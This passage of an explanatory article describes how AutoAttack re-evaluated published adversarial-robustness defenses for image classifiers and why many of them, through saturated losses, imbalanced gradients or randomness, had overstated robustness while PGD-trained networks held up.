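| **Training with a multi-step attack** | | | | |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% | −2.97 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 87.11% | 57.4% | 54.92% | −2.48 |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% | −4.58 |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% | −3.35 |
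| Qin and colleagues | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% | +0.03 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
| **Other defenses** | | | | |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% | −23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% | −32.25 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% | −39.97 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% | −33.90 |
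| Mustafa and colleagues | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% | −32.04 |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% | −31.40 |

The limit is ε = 8/255, or 0.031 for TRADES and k-winners-take-all.

Before the re-evaluation, several of the other defenses seemed both more accurate on original images and more robust. Bilateral adversarial training, for instance, appeared to beat Mądry's network by almost 6 points on original images and almost 20 under attack. Under AutoAttack, it was 17 points less robust. The last two defenses in the table gave practically no protection at this ε. For comparison, RobustBench, the public leaderboard that scores classifiers with AutoAttack, lists a CIFAR-10 network with no defense at 94.78% accuracy on original images and 0% under attack.

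A model's training method does not perfectly predict how far its reported robust accuracy will fall under AutoAttack. A method that penalizes sharp curvature in the loss function, and does not train on attacked images, dropped less than 3 points on each of two networks (from 41.4% to 38.50%, and from 36.3% to 33.70%). So a defense could have an accurate reported figure without using PGD adversarial training.

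Adding adversarial training to another defense did not guarantee an accurate figure either. Pang's group had also combined its new loss with adversarial training and reported 55.0%. AutoAttack reduced this to 43.48%, which is still close to the result for Mądry's network. An earlier defense from the same group, which trains three networks to make different mistakes, did much worse. The group had reported 34.0% with adversarial training and 30.4% without it. When Croce and Hein tested both versions at the smaller limit of 0.02, they fell to about 1% or less.

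### How the ranking changed

Croce and Hein's main CIFAR-10 comparison covers 25 models at ε = 8/255. Ranked by reported robust accuracy, adversarial interpolation is first with 68.7%, bilateral adversarial training is second with 66.9%, and Mądry's network, published in 2018, is 17th. Ranked by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, Mądry's network rises to 10th, while adversarial interpolation falls to 17th and bilateral adversarial training to 22nd.

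Seven models had reported higher robust accuracy than Mądry's network but scored lower under AutoAttack. Two of them scored within 3 points of it, a gap too small to support strong conclusions about the methods. The other five scored at least 7 points below it. They were the feature scattering and adversarial interpolation models, two bilateral adversarial training models, and one trained with sensible adversarial learning, which fell from 57.23% to 34.22%. A researcher who relied on the published numbers in early 2020 would have ranked several methods above a two-year-old baseline that was more robust.

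Carmon's model ranked first at 59.53%. A model from Alayrac and colleagues, who also used extra unlabeled images, ranked second, and its reported 56.30% fell only to 56.03%. Croce and Hein concluded that the most robust defenses were variations on adversarial training, and that extra training data had brought real progress. They also noted that larger networks were not necessarily more robust.

In April 2026, RobustBench still listed Mądry's network at 44.04% robust accuracy, 79th of 99 entries. Four of the five models that had reported higher robust accuracy were also on the list, all ranked below it. The top model, trained with 300 million synthetic images, had a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

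### MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

On MNIST, the usual perturbation limit is ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is much larger than on CIFAR-10 because the digits are mostly pure black and white. Eight of the nine models lost between 1 and 7 points of robust accuracy. Mądry's MNIST network went from 89.62% to 88.50%, and TRADES from 95.60% to 92.81%. The ninth model, a defense that maps the network's features through a set of smooth functions, fell from 64.25% to zero, the largest loss in the study.

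The most robust MNIST model also provides a check on AutoAttack's accuracy. Its developers trained it so that they could prove a lower bound on its robust accuracy, which was 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so no future attack can lower that figure by more than 0.64 points. The other models have no such tight bound, so this result doesn't show that AutoAttack is equally accurate on them.

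Too few CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models were tested to draw broad conclusions about defenses on those datasets. Both CIFAR-100 models used adversarial training, and their robust accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.42% and from 28.1% to 18.95%. An adversarially trained ImageNet model fell from 33.38% to 27.6% at ε = 4/255. With only 1,000 images, the standard error on the 27.6% figure is about 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

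For ℓ2 changes, the five CIFAR-10 models lost between 0.09 and 3.92 points. The ImageNet model lost 6.79.

### Randomized defenses

Because a randomized classifier's labels vary between runs, Croce and Hein classified each altered image five times and averaged the results. When several attacks had altered the same image, they used the version the model misclassified most often. They also changed Square Attack to average its loss over 20 runs of the network before deciding whether to keep a square-shaped change.

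In nine tests on six models from three papers, AutoAttack always found lower accuracy than reported. In seven of the tests, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower. For ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, accuracy fell from the reported 40.8% to 18.2%. For ME-Net with adversarial training, it fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

Croce and Hein found that refining images before classification added much less to JEM's robustness than reported. JEM is a classifier that can also model what natural images look like, and it can use random steps to refine an image before classifying it. At ε = 8/255, its reported robust accuracy was 19.8% without refinement and 47.6% with ten steps, a gain of almost 28 points. Croce and Hein attacked the version without refinement and tested the same altered images on the version with ten steps. Accuracy was 6.36% without refinement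 and 9.92% with it, a gain of less than 4 points, even though the images had not been designed to defeat the refinement.

### How comparable are the figures?

The drop from a reported figure to AutoAttack's depends partly on how strong an attack the original researchers used, which varied widely. Qin's group used more computation than AutoAttack does. The 47.04% for Mądry's network came from a single run of PGD with 20 steps in December 2017. Mądry's group had released the weights of this network for its public challenge, and it is a different network from the one in the group's paper. According to the *cifar10 challenge* page, outside researchers had already reduced its accuracy to 44.71% by August 2018. AutoAttack therefore lowered the best known figure by 0.67 points, although the table shows a loss of 3 points.

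Some papers had measured robust accuracy on only part of the test set. Croce and Hein warn in their code's documentation that a reported figure may even belong to a different model trained with the same defense. When they ran ordinary PGD on the CIFAR-100 model that fell from 28.1% to 18.95%, they found an accuracy of about 21%, so AutoAttack's new features don't explain most of the 9-point gap. Either the original attack was much weaker than ordinary PGD can be, or the reported figure was for another model. For JEM, Croce and Hein estimated the reported figures from the paper's plots.

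Retraining a model can also change its robustness. *Bag of tricks for adversarial training* (2021) compared the settings of two well-known training programs, which differed in details such as how strongly they penalized large weights and how they chose PGD's starting point. These differences alone could shift robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 points. Differences in training could therefore explain the entire 3.15-point drop in one of the three models that Croce and Hein retrained, but not plausibly the drops in the other two, from 15.5% to 0.26% and from 64.25% to zero.

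These problems make drops of a few points hard to interpret, but they matter much less for drops of 20 or 30. They also don't affect the AutoAttack figures, which come from running the same procedure on known models. But ranking the models by these figures doesn't quite rank the methods used to train them, because the networks differed in size and some had extra training data.

The gap between reported and AutoAttack accuracy mostly closed once researchers began using AutoAttack in their own papers. Croce and Hein kept adding models to their online list during 2020, and for many of the later entries the two figures differ by no more than a few hundredths of a point. One model from Gowal and colleagues, for example, had a reported accuracy of 65.87% and scored 65.88% under AutoAttack. According to RobustBench, Gowal's group had evaluated it with AutoAttack and an additional targeted attack.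 Other entries from that year still showed large gaps. A variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images dropped from 65.04% to 56.29%, and manifold regularization, a defense released in the same month as AutoAttack, dropped from 71.22% to 1.35%.

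## Why did so many defenses lose most of their reported robustness?

Besides AutoAttack's combined score, Croce and Hein recorded the accuracy left by each of its four attacks when run alone. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the three attacks that use gradients left between 44.28% and 44.75% accuracy, so the choice among them made almost no difference. On many of the defenses that collapsed, one attack left most of the network's accuracy while another left little or none. These gaps help identify what went wrong because only the attack changes.

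### Saturated losses

In *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers by moving their decision boundaries directly. Their method locates points on the boundary around each training image, then adjusts the weights to keep the boundary at least a set distance from every correctly classified image. For the CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, this distance was 0.045, more than the attack limit of 0.031. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't move the boundary, so the training objective doesn't keep the logits small.

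The network labels 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. APGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced this to 79.67%, while targeted APGD on the DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. Changing the step size didn't help the cross-entropy attack, as six versions of PGD, and APGD with five restarts, all left accuracy at exactly 78.94%. This is what one would expect if the computed gradient is zero, because zero multiplied by any step size is still zero.

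Croce and Hein confirmed the cause by dividing the network's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and running ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss each time. With the original logits, the gradient underflowed to zero for almost every pixel value, so the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits prevented the underflow without changing the network's robustness, and the same attack then gave a much more accurate estimate of that robustness.

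This model does not appear among the collapsed defenses because Atzmon and colleagues found the problem themselves. While revising their paper, they noticed that PGD was a much stronger attack on the margin loss than on cross-entropy, and they published the robust accuracy under both, 79.74% for cross-entropy and 43.17% for the margin loss. AutoAttack reduced the lower figure by only 2.95 points. If they had published only the cross-entropy result, the drop would have been almost 40 points, about as large as any on CIFAR-10. The training method does not always cause saturation. On a smaller network trained the same way, the two losses gave nearly equal results, 38.45% and 38.54%.

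Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the cross-entropy loss during training. They chose a fixed center for each class in the space of the network's internal features, with the centers spread as far apart as possible, and trained the network to place each image's features near the center of its class:

L = ½ ‖f − μ_y‖²

Here f is the image's feature vector and μ_y is the center for the correct class. Pang's group hoped that packing each class's features closely together would make better use of the training data, since robust training seems to need more data than ordinary training.

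A rough calculation shows why this could defeat an attack that maximizes cross-entropy. In the group's experiments, the ten centers were 10 units from the origin and about 14.9 units from each other. Suppose the logits are minus half the squared distance to each center, as in an earlier loss from the same group. An image whose features sit exactly on the right center then has a logit about 111 higher than that of any other class. Each wrong class gets a probability of about e^−111, or 10^−48, which single precision rounds to zero. The gradient available to a cross-entropy attack therefore shrinks as the network gets better at its training objective.

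Without adversarial training, the network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy. Targeted APGD on the DLR loss and targeted FAB each reduced accuracy to 0.00%. Even Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 35.82%.

When Pang's group combined the new loss with 10-step PGD adversarial training, the network kept 57.07% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, 43.50% under targeted DLR and 43.48% under the full AutoAttack ensemble. The cross-entropy attack overestimated robustness by 89 points without adversarial training and by 14 with it. The robustness that survived AutoAttack came from adversarial training, since the new loss alone provided none. The networks also differed in depth (110 layers without adversarial training and 32 with it), but this could hardly explain the 43-point difference in their accuracy under AutoAttack. Even in the group's own tests, replacing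 cross-entropy with the new loss raised the accuracy of a PGD-trained network only from 53.9% to 55.0%.

An attack can be adapted to a defense and still be weak, as Pang and colleagues' evaluation of their own defense shows. They adapted PGD to push the features away from the correct center or toward a wrong one. On a 32-layer network without adversarial training, 50 steps of these attacks left accuracy at 24.8% and 26.6%. They also ran SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from many small random changes. It left accuracy at 37.0% at its strongest setting, and they took its results as evidence that the gradients were not masked. But when Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD with the margin loss on the 110-layer network, accuracy fell to about 0.5%.

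### Unbalanced gradients

Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial training and bilateral adversarial training also did well against cross-entropy attacks, but for a different reason. The table shows their accuracy under each attack, with Mądry's network for comparison.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
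| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

The gradients of these four defenses could guide an attack, but within the usual limit on ε they often guided it the wrong way. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran PGD on the defenses with no effective limit on ε, and it succeeded on every image, so vanishing gradients do not explain these results.

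Ma's group explains this by splitting the margin loss into its two terms, the highest wrong-class logit and minus the correct-class logit. The gradient of the loss is the sum of their gradients:

∇(z_max − z_y) = ∇z_max + ∇(−z_y)

If one logit's gradient is much larger than the other's, it determines the attack's direction almost by itself, and moving in that direction may not change the predicted label. Suppose the input is a single number that the attacker can move up or down by 2. Near the starting point, moving up by one unit lowers the correct logit by 3 and the wrong logit by 1. The margin loss rises by 2, so the attack moves up. But if the correct logit soon stops falling, the attack reaches the upper limit without changing the label. Moving down would have raised the wrong logit until it overtook the correct one. The wrong logit's gradient points down, but the correct logit's larger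 gradient outweighs it.

To test this on real networks, Ma's group ran 20-step PGD on each term of the margin loss separately. On a network with ordinary PGD adversarial training, raising the wrong-class logit alone was less effective than maximizing the full margin loss, as expected of an attack that ignores the correct-class logit, but it was more effective on all four defenses. For one image, lowering the correct-class logit led into a flat region, while an attack in the opposite direction could succeed even though it initially raised that logit.

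The group then built an attack called margin decomposition. In a 100-step run, the first 20 steps use only one of the margin loss's two terms, switching terms at each restart. The other 80 steps use the full loss. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks to zero. The group also formed a new ensemble by replacing AutoAttack's targeted APGD and Square Attack with versions of margin decomposition. The table shows the models' remaining accuracy under each method.

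| Model | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack | New ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% | 36.25% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% | 36.55% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% | 33.84% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% | 36.48% |
| PGD adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% | 44.45% |

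The bilateral model here differs from the one in the previous table. Margin decomposition lowered accuracy by 20 to 28 points more than PGD did on the four defenses, but by less than a point more on the PGD-trained network. AutoAttack lowered accuracy even further. The new ensemble from Ma's group improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.40 points across the 17 models tested, and it did slightly worse on adversarial interpolation. The group therefore offers a reason for the original overestimates, but it found little that AutoAttack had missed.

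The comparison with PGD also changes both the loss and the step size. The group's PGD baseline used a step size of 0.8/255, while margin decomposition started at 16/255, so some of the improvement may come from larger steps. The group's test with SPSA gives cleaner evidence. With the same number of queries, switching to the two-stage loss raised the attack's success rate from 24.8% to 40.3% on adversarial interpolation, from 28.2% to 45.6% on feature scattering, and from 37.9% to 48.8% on sensible adversarial training.

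Ma and colleagues suspect that label smoothing is a common cause. Label smoothing trains a network to assign some probability to the wrong classes, split evenly among them, instead of giving it all to the correct class. This encourages equal logits for the wrong classes, which tends to shrink their gradients. Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training all use label smoothing. When the group added it to ordinary PGD adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%. Accuracy under margin decomposition stayed almost the same (44.70% and 44.54%), so the gain under PGD did not reflect greater robustness.

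Six points is much less than the gaps for the real defenses, so smoothing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ma's group suggests that PGD adversarial training partly counteracts the effect of smoothing, because the attack pushes training images toward particular wrong classes, which keeps the logits for those classes from becoming equal. For sensible adversarial training, which stops altering an image once the loss passes a threshold, the group offers a similar explanation but no controlled test.

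### Why more computation did not help, but larger steps did

Evaluators often run an attack for longer when they suspect it is weak. Ma's group ran PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each, or 40,000 steps per image, which reduced accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70% on adversarial interpolation and from 68.64% to 64.10% on feature scattering. Starting from different points helped little because the misleading directions extended over much of the threat set. Momentum weakened the attack on three of the four defenses, presumably because it carried the attack further in the wrong direction.

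Larger steps were more effective. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 iterations and five restarts.

| Model | Step size ε/10 | Step size ε/4 | Step size 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.16% | 58.24% | 51.29% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% |
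| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |

A step of 2ε always moves a pixel value to one end of its allowed range, so each step moves the image to a corner of the threat set. The attack computes a new gradient there and takes another step. This gradient-informed random search tries many distant points, whereas small steps keep following the misleading gradient near the original image. On Mądry's network, where the gradient is reliable, large steps did worse than small ones.

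Some defenses also lost much more robustness to targeted attacks than to untargeted ones. Feature scattering had 48.96% robust accuracy against untargeted APGD with the DLR loss, but 37.29% against the targeted version. The gap was also about 12 points for adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial training, but less than 2 points for Mądry's network. Targeting each wrong class in turn makes the attack search directions it would otherwise not search.

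Ma's group also checked the four defenses for the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed, and found none. One-step attacks did worse than PGD, random sampling found no new adversarial examples, and neither SPSA nor images transferred from another network beat PGD. But whether a black-box attack beats a gradient-based one depends on which black-box attack is used. In Croce and Hein's results, Square Attack beat APGD with the cross-entropy loss by 3 to 5 points on three of the four models. A stronger black-box attack would therefore have revealed a problem, but greatly understated its size.

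### Randomized defenses

A randomized classifier can produce a different gradient for the same image on each run, so an attack that uses a single gradient may step in the wrong direction by chance. The averaging technique that Athalye's group used, called Expectation over Transformation, relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[ L(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇L(t(x)) ]

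Here t is the random change the defense makes to the image x, and E is the average over all such changes. The attacker computes the gradient several times at the same image, averages the results, then takes one step.

Each PGD step in an ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is 1, and the defense's randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single gradient then has the correct sign only about 63% of the time. Averaging 20 gradients, as Croce and Hein did, reduces the standard deviation to about 0.67 and makes the sign correct about 93% of the time.

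ME-Net defends by deleting and reconstructing pixels. APGD on cross-entropy alone, with averaged gradients, reduced its robust accuracy to 21.5%, about half the reported 40.8%. Noisy gradients may have protected ME-Net in its original tests, but Croce and Hein did not report a run without averaging, so the results do not isolate the effect of the noise. Even with adversarial training, ME-Net had only 26.3% robust accuracy under the full attack, well below the 44.04% of Mądry's network, which has no random reconstruction.

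Randomness does not always lead to a large overestimate of robustness. The robust accuracy of a randomized ensemble of five residual networks fell from a reported 51.48% to 45.56% on re-evaluation, a drop similar to those of many deterministic models.

It also explains little of why JEM-10, the version of JEM with ten random refinement steps, fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. Croce and Hein did not average gradients for this model because they found that its random component had little influence. At half the usual limit, ε = 4/255, their attack reduced the robust accuracy of JEM-10 from 72.6% to 47.97% and that of the unrefined version from 50.8% to 42.55%. The gain from refinement therefore shrank from almost 22 points to about 5.

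The problem has persisted in newer defenses. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2025 study of diffusion-based purification, a defense that uses a generative model to clean images through many random steps. The defense's apparent robustness collapsed when the attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness.

### Collapsed defenses that used adversarial training

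At least six of the eleven deterministic models that lost 23 points or more were trained on altered images, so the failures were not limited to defenses without adversarial training. These six were the four models with unbalanced gradients, a second bilateral model, and the adversarially trained version of the three-network ensemble from Pang's group. Most of them differed from Mądry's network in how they altered the images or the labels.

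Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, ignored the labels when altering their training images because they were concerned about label leaking, in which a network learns to predict the correct label from the pattern that the attack adds instead of from the picture. Their method changes a batch of images to maximize the distance between the features of the originals and those of the altered versions, then trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels.

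Feature scattering trains on images that can differ greatly from the originals in their features without being the ones most likely to fool the classifier. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their method departs from the usual min-max problem. A low loss on the attacked images is at least some evidence of robustness in PGD adversarial training, but in feature scattering it shows only that the network can handle scattered features.

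Among the other methods, sensible adversarial training stops its attack early, so the network may never train on the most damaging images. Adversarial interpolation and bilateral training alter the labels along with the images. Ma's group describes the bilateral method as using PGD to make its images, so a weak training attack cannot explain every case.

JARN, a defense that trains a network so that its gradients look like natural images, kept 0.26% accuracy under AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests. Ma's group tested a version that adds one-step adversarial training, and it kept about 16.5%. The one-step attack probably provided some real robustness, but much less than PGD adversarial training usually does. The four defenses with unbalanced gradients kept between 27% and 37%, so they had moderate real robustness, but their reported figures greatly overstated it.

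### Was the model or the evaluation at fault?

Every overestimate of robustness is an evaluation error, but some of these errors were much easier to avoid than others. Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD with a step size of ε/4, 100 iterations and five restarts, on both the cross-entropy loss and the margin loss. Researchers were already using both losses by 2018, so these runs indicate what a careful but conventional evaluation could have found.

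| Model | Reported | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 13.79% | 14.75% | 0.28% |
| Three-network ensemble, with adversarial training | 34.0% | 5.96% | 6.09% | 1.02% |
| Smooth feature mapping (MNIST) | 64.25% | 20.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| New training loss, without adversarial training | 31.4% | 85.73% | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 66.79% | 55.30% | 36.64% |
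| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.42% | 66.61% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 57.23% | 58.24% | 55.90% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.10% | 65.86% | 26.93% |

For Mustafa's model, the three-network ensemble and the MNIST defense, ordinary PGD on cross-entropy would have removed more than half of the reported robustness, so most of the error came from the original evaluation, unless the published figure was for a different model. Attacking cross-entropy was useless against the network with Pang's new loss, but changing only the attack's loss would have exposed the problem.

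The four defenses with unbalanced gradients lost their reported robustness for a different reason. Their developers had reported roughly what the standard test of the time, PGD, would show, but that test failed because of how the networks' gradients behaved. Ordinary PGD with either loss gave figures within about 7 points of the reported ones, and PGD on cross-entropy made all four look more robust than their developers had claimed. Varying the step size in a conventional evaluation could still have given a clue. On feature scattering, increasing the margin attack's step size from ε/4 to 2ε lowered accuracy from 55.30% to 48.59%, while the same change on Mądry's network raised it from 45.82% to 47.47%.

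## Why did models trained against projected gradient attacks hold up?

Most networks trained with PGD adversarial training lost only a few percentage points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The defenses that collapsed had gradients that were zero, noisy or misleading. PGD training could in principle produce such a network too, because it lowers the loss on the images that PGD finds. That loss can fall either because the network becomes robust or because PGD fails to find the images that would fool it.

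Researchers have offered two explanations. One is that PGD is too hard to evade during training. The other is that the training makes the loss nearly linear around each image, so local search works well. The comparison may also have favored these networks, because AutoAttack is largely an improved PGD.

### Evading the training attack

A network trained against an attack that is easy to evade, such as the one-step FGSM, can remain vulnerable to stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images and tested it at the usual ε of 8. It correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered images, compared with 90.3% of unaltered images and 0.0% of PGD-altered images. The group explains that FGSM produces a very restricted set of altered images, which the network learns to recognize.

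This network also shows a classic symptom of gradient masking. FGSM images transferred from a separate, ordinary network lowered its accuracy to 53.7%, so the black-box attack was far more effective than white-box FGSM. On the PGD-trained network, the white-box attack was stronger.

PGD is harder to evade than FGSM because it computes a new gradient after every step. A network can defeat FGSM by distorting the loss right around the original image, but PGD soon leaves that region. PGD also starts from a new random point each time an image comes up in training, so the network's gradients would have to mislead it along many different paths. In the group's experiments, very small networks trained against PGD did not develop such gradients. They ended up giving every image the same label, which made them useless as classifiers but meant that attacks could not change their predictions.

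Mądry's group found similar losses across 100,000 restarts, which suggests that PGD's result did not depend on a lucky start. Even between two peaks, the loss stayed well above its value at a random point. The final losses were also much lower on PGD-trained networks than on ordinary ones.

But consistent results across restarts are weak evidence of robustness by themselves, because many starts can all miss the same higher maxima of the loss. This happened with the feature scattering and adversarial interpolation defenses, where accuracy was roughly 30 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD with 100 restarts.

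### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can work if FGSM starts from a random point in the threat set, as *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed on CIFAR-10. The paper compared this method with "free" adversarial training, an earlier shortcut that repeats each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the image and the network's weights. The table shows accuracy at ε = 8/255.

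| Training attack | Original images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Free adversarial training | 85.96% | 46.33% |
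| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The PGD test used 50 steps and ten restarts, except that the figure for free training comes from its developers, who used 20 steps.

The two zeros result from what Wong's group called catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy suddenly drops to zero during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed one such collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM's single step was finding images nearly as damaging as PGD's. After the collapse it no longer did, and training stopped correcting the network's real weaknesses.

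Networks that avoided this collapse held up under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 43.21% for the random-start FGSM network, down from a reported 46.06%, and 41.47% for free training, down from 46.19%. These drops of 2.85 and 4.72 points are similar to those of networks trained with multi-step PGD. A strong training attack is therefore not necessary, as long as the network does not learn to evade the weaker one.

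Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by spreading the training images over the whole threat set instead of only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every image from ten-step PGD to a corner before training on it. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for the usual method, so the spread was not the reason. They argue that a random start helps by making the average change smaller, equivalent to about 7/255 per pixel value instead of 8/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did almost as well as the random-start version (45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping).

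A random start does not remove the danger either. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it raised the largest workable ε only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, though at larger ε, so using more than one step makes evasion harder but does not rule it out.

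*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives more direct support to the idea that multi-step attacks undo masking. Its training method measures robust accuracy on held-out images during training. When that accuracy drops sharply, the method switches from FGSM to ten-step PGD for a few batches, which helps the network regain its robustness.

### A nearly linear loss

The second explanation concerns the shape of the loss. If the loss is linear throughout the threat set, then changing pixel value i by δ_i gives

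L(x + δ) = L(x) + Σ g_i · δ_i

where g_i is the gradient for that pixel value. Each term can be maximized separately by moving the value by ε in the direction of g_i's sign. This is exactly the FGSM step, so one step finds the worst image in the threat set and masking is impossible. PGD can tolerate some curvature, because it corrects its direction as it goes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network's loss is to linear within the threat set. They took the loss gradient at an image and at a random point in its threat set, computed the cosine of the angle between them, and averaged over images. This gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. When FGSM training collapsed at epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. In PGD training it declined gradually. The network had an alignment of 0.85 even before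 training, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

The fall in alignment could be a side effect of the collapse rather than its cause. To find out, they added a penalty called GradAlign to FGSM training:

Ω = E( 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) )

Here η is a random change within the threat set, and E is the average over images and changes. The penalty increases with the angle between the two gradients. Training with it took about three times as long as with FGSM alone, but it prevented the collapse at every limit tested, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. It did so without a stronger attack, which is good evidence that local linearity matters in its own right.

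They also traced the collapse to a single filter in a tiny network with one convolutional layer and four filters. During the collapse, this filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. Setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

Two of the defenses Croce and Hein tested enforce smoothness directly. Qin's group penalized departures from linearity, using an iterative search to find the point in the threat set where the loss was least linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group penalized curvature, measured using the FGSM point. The table shows accuracy under each attack, with three adversarially trained networks for comparison.

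| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity (Qin) | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% | 52.81% |
| Curvature, larger network | 41.72% | 38.50% | 38.97% | 47.69% | 38.50% | 41.4% |
| Curvature, smaller network | 36.65% | 33.70% | 34.08% | 43.46% | 33.70% | 36.3% |
| Random-start FGSM | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% | 46.06% |
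| Free training | 43.66% | 41.64% | 43.44% | 51.95% | 41.47% | 46.19% |
| PGD training (Mądry) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |

None of the three smoothness-trained networks lost more than 3 points, and the attacks ranked in much the same order as on the adversarially trained networks. Qin's method runs a multi-step search during training and takes about as much compute as PGD training, so its success fits either explanation. The curvature networks are a cleaner test because the curvature penalty involves no such search, and their reported figures were still roughly right.

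Three networks are a small sample. Smoothness made the measurements reliable but did not make the networks especially robust, and both curvature networks were less robust than Mądry's. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also note that methods of this kind have not surpassed standard adversarial training.

The loss of a PGD-trained network is also only roughly linear. If it were exactly linear, FGSM would do as well as PGD, but Mądry's network was about 10 points more accurate under FGSM. A smooth loss can also lead an attack to the wrong place. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Alayrac, Uesato et al., 2019) plots the loss around four CIFAR-10 images on which a targeted attack succeeded but PGD failed, even with 200 steps and 20 restarts. The surfaces were rather smooth, and PGD moved in the same direction from much of the threat set. The paper calls this smoothness only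 weak evidence against masking. Near-linearity can explain why PGD comes close to the true robust accuracy, but PGD can still miss adversarial examples.

### Does AutoAttack favor these models?

The developers of these networks trained them on PGD images and then measured their robustness with PGD. AutoAttack's strongest attack on them, targeted APGD, is also a form of PGD, with better steps and a different loss. Sixteen of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255 lost less than 6 points. Adding AutoAttack's other three attacks to targeted APGD lowered these models' accuracy by at most another 0.30 points.

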